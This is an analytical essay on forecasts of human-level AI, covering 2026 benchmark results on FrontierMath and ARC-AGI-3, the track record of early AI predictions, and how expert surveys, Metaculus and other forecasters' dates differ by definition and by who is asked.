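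The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors therefore explain part of the low early scores, but only a small part. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. A rise from 9% to 97.6% in 14 months is nearly as impressive as a rise from 5%.

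Optimists didn't expect this either. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author, who thinks human-level AI is likely by 2035, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into small games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

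Those scores use the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. The higher score is still some evidence of what the complete product can do, though people designed the features that raised it.

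Neither test shows whether machines are creative. Epoch's problems have known answers, so a solution can be new to the system that finds it but not new in history, and in ARC-AGI-3 the designers decide what counts as winning. The original proofs of 2026 are much better evidence of creativity. Human-level ability covers many kinds of task, so no score on one kind of puzzle can establish it. In the month that Astra mastered Tier 4, the best agents still failed most of the office tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

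Kokotajlo's imaginary skeptic argues that machines need far too much data to learn new things. The ARC result weakens that argument, because a system that works out an unfamiliar game as it plays is learning from very little data, at least during that game.

### The optimists' record

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found beautiful. Chess took 40 years. An important theorem took 39 years if you count a 1996 computer proof in algebra, or 69 if you count only the results of 2026. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Machines still cannot do this. Markram's promise of a human brain in ten years also failed.

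Simon and Newell were right that machines would do these particular things but badly wrong about when. They predicted ten years, and it took roughly four to seven times as long. If someone in 2026 says that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, and is wrong by the same factor, it will arrive between 2042 and 2054. Two old forecasts are a poor basis for correcting new ones, but they show that a forecast can be far too optimistic and still be off by decades rather than centuries.

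Other experts of that era were more cautious. Muehlhauser describes a survey of British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, in which almost all thought human-level computing was more than 20 years off and many chose 50 years or longer. He concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, that people now commonly exaggerate how much hype there was, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

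The best-known study of old forecasts is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later found that this result rested on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column about how people reached their predictions as a record of who was an expert. The study therefore doesn't show that expertise is worthless in predicting AI, but the error doesn't affect the finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead.

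Muehlhauser similarly worried that someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later seems overconfident. He noticed that the median forecast had been getting later by about a year every year, as would happen if people always gave the same number of years.

Since then the pattern has changed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the fourth survey in a series that began in 2016. In December 2024, the researchers surveyed predicted that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, 18 years ahead. In 2016 the answer was 45 years ahead. Although 18 years is in the middle of the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, a habit of always predicting 20 years can't explain why the estimate fell by more than half.

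On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median dates for two well-known questions about general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as models passed one test after another. In July 2026 the medians were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a fuller version. The fuller version has to assemble a model car as well as pass exams and hold a long conversation, so a forecaster can be very impressed by the proofs of 2026 and still expect the robotics to take longer.

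Some recent optimists have done well. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights, and in mathematics such systems did arrive that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 in its previous exercise were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The same forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on a year of benchmark scores is a reason to listen to them, but it is only weak support for the 2030 date, because they could still be wrong about what those scores lead to.

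### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

People cite the 2023 survey, the largest of its kind at the time with 2,778 participants, both for the view that experts expect human-level AI around mid-century and for the view that they expect it next century, depending on which of two questions they use. One question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

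These answers don't fit together:

1. Every occupation is made up of tasks.
2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply.
3. So full automation can't become feasible later than high-level machine intelligence.

Deciding which tasks to do and fitting them together are also part of a job, but they are tasks themselves, so this is only a minor objection to the first step. It is hard to see how they could take another 69 years.

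Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, though they suggest several possibilities. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations may have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to ignore adoption. They had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs brings specific obstacles to mind, as Hanson would expect.

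Among the jobs AI researchers expected to be automated last, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth, with 39. The researchers were evidently more inclined to think that their own field would resist automation than that artists' work would.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the answer was 17 years away. When they gave probabilities for set years instead, the 50% point was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they average the two.

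AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and fits and averages them differently. It gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That is probably a fairer summary of what these researchers believed in 2023 than either headline date. The survey also asked researchers how far their own areas had come, as Hanson did. Grace and colleagues calculate that the median answer implied human-level performance in that area within 19 years.

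By the December 2024 round, the two dates had moved to 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that 10% of those invited responded, leaving 1,580 usable answers, and that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when published in September 2026 and predate nearly all the results in this section.

### The dates now, and what each one means

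The definitions behind current forecasts differ enough to account for a good part of the spread.

| Forecast | Central date | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, tasks (2024) | 2042 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply, including physical ones |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations (2024) | 2098 | Machines that could do every job better and more cheaply |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
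| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | 2047, on the same condition | The same |
| Metaculus (2026) | 2032 | One system that passes exams, converses at length and assembles a model car |
| AI Futures Project's own view | About 2028 to 2033 | AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks |
| Scott Alexander | 2034 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave a median 80% chance of that agreement, and half of 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050. This is only approximate, because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. Without the condition, the experts' median date would be later than 2050.

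The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. He distinguishes the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge work from the date when it actually does half of it, and thinks there is an even chance that the second will come within ten years of the first. Two forecasters with the same views about AI could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is predicting ability and the other adoption.

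Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those at universities were more skeptical about explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have a financial and reputational stake in them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centered on the 2030s, while the largest recent expert survey available at the time gave 2047.

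Most of the earliest dates depend on AI speeding up AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. How much the agents achieved with that effort is much harder to measure. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two. Experts on AI forecasting said 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, said 8%.

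### Who still says centuries

Hardly any prominent skeptic now claims that human-level AI is centuries away. LeCun, for example, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he repeated this in September 2026. But in a 2025 interview that 80,000 Hours quotes, he said of the timing, "It's not centuries. It may not be decades. It's several years." He thinks researchers need a different kind of system and will find it fairly soon.

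Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, which is a claim about the present, but he has also made a forecast that is easy to score. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Machines already seem close to doing the last of these. Marcus could win comfortably, but that would not be evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2127.

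Some people reject the idea of a date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. Four of them (3.9%) said that AGI could never exist, and another 22.3% said it already did. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and "a wide range" is open to interpretation. Over half thought that a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary, but someone can believe that without expecting a long wait.

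Predictions that human-level AI is centuries away still appear mainly in the tails of survey results. Muehlhauser cites a survey, published in 2014, of the most-cited living AI scientists. Their median date for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2070, but the average was 2168, so a few of them must have given dates very far in the future. In the 2023 survey, the curve for occupations seems not to reach 80% until about 2843, going by AI Impacts' figures. Grace and colleagues did not ask about the 29th century. They fitted a smooth curve to three answers from each person, so if someone gave a low probability for the next 50 years, the remaining probability was spread over later dates, some of them centuries away.

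The best current argument for a long wait is probably that progress will slow down. 80,000 Hours expects growth in chips and researchers to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032, because only one company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and the supply of talented researchers is finite. If growth in both slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. At that pace, a wait of 200 years would require human-level AI to be 57 to 80 years away at today's rate of progress, which is much later than any central date in the table except the one for all occupations. Progress could slow even further, or stop for a long time because of a war or a ban. Someone who expects a wait of centuries for one of those reasons is forecasting economics or politics, and that forecast depends very little on the complexity of the brain.
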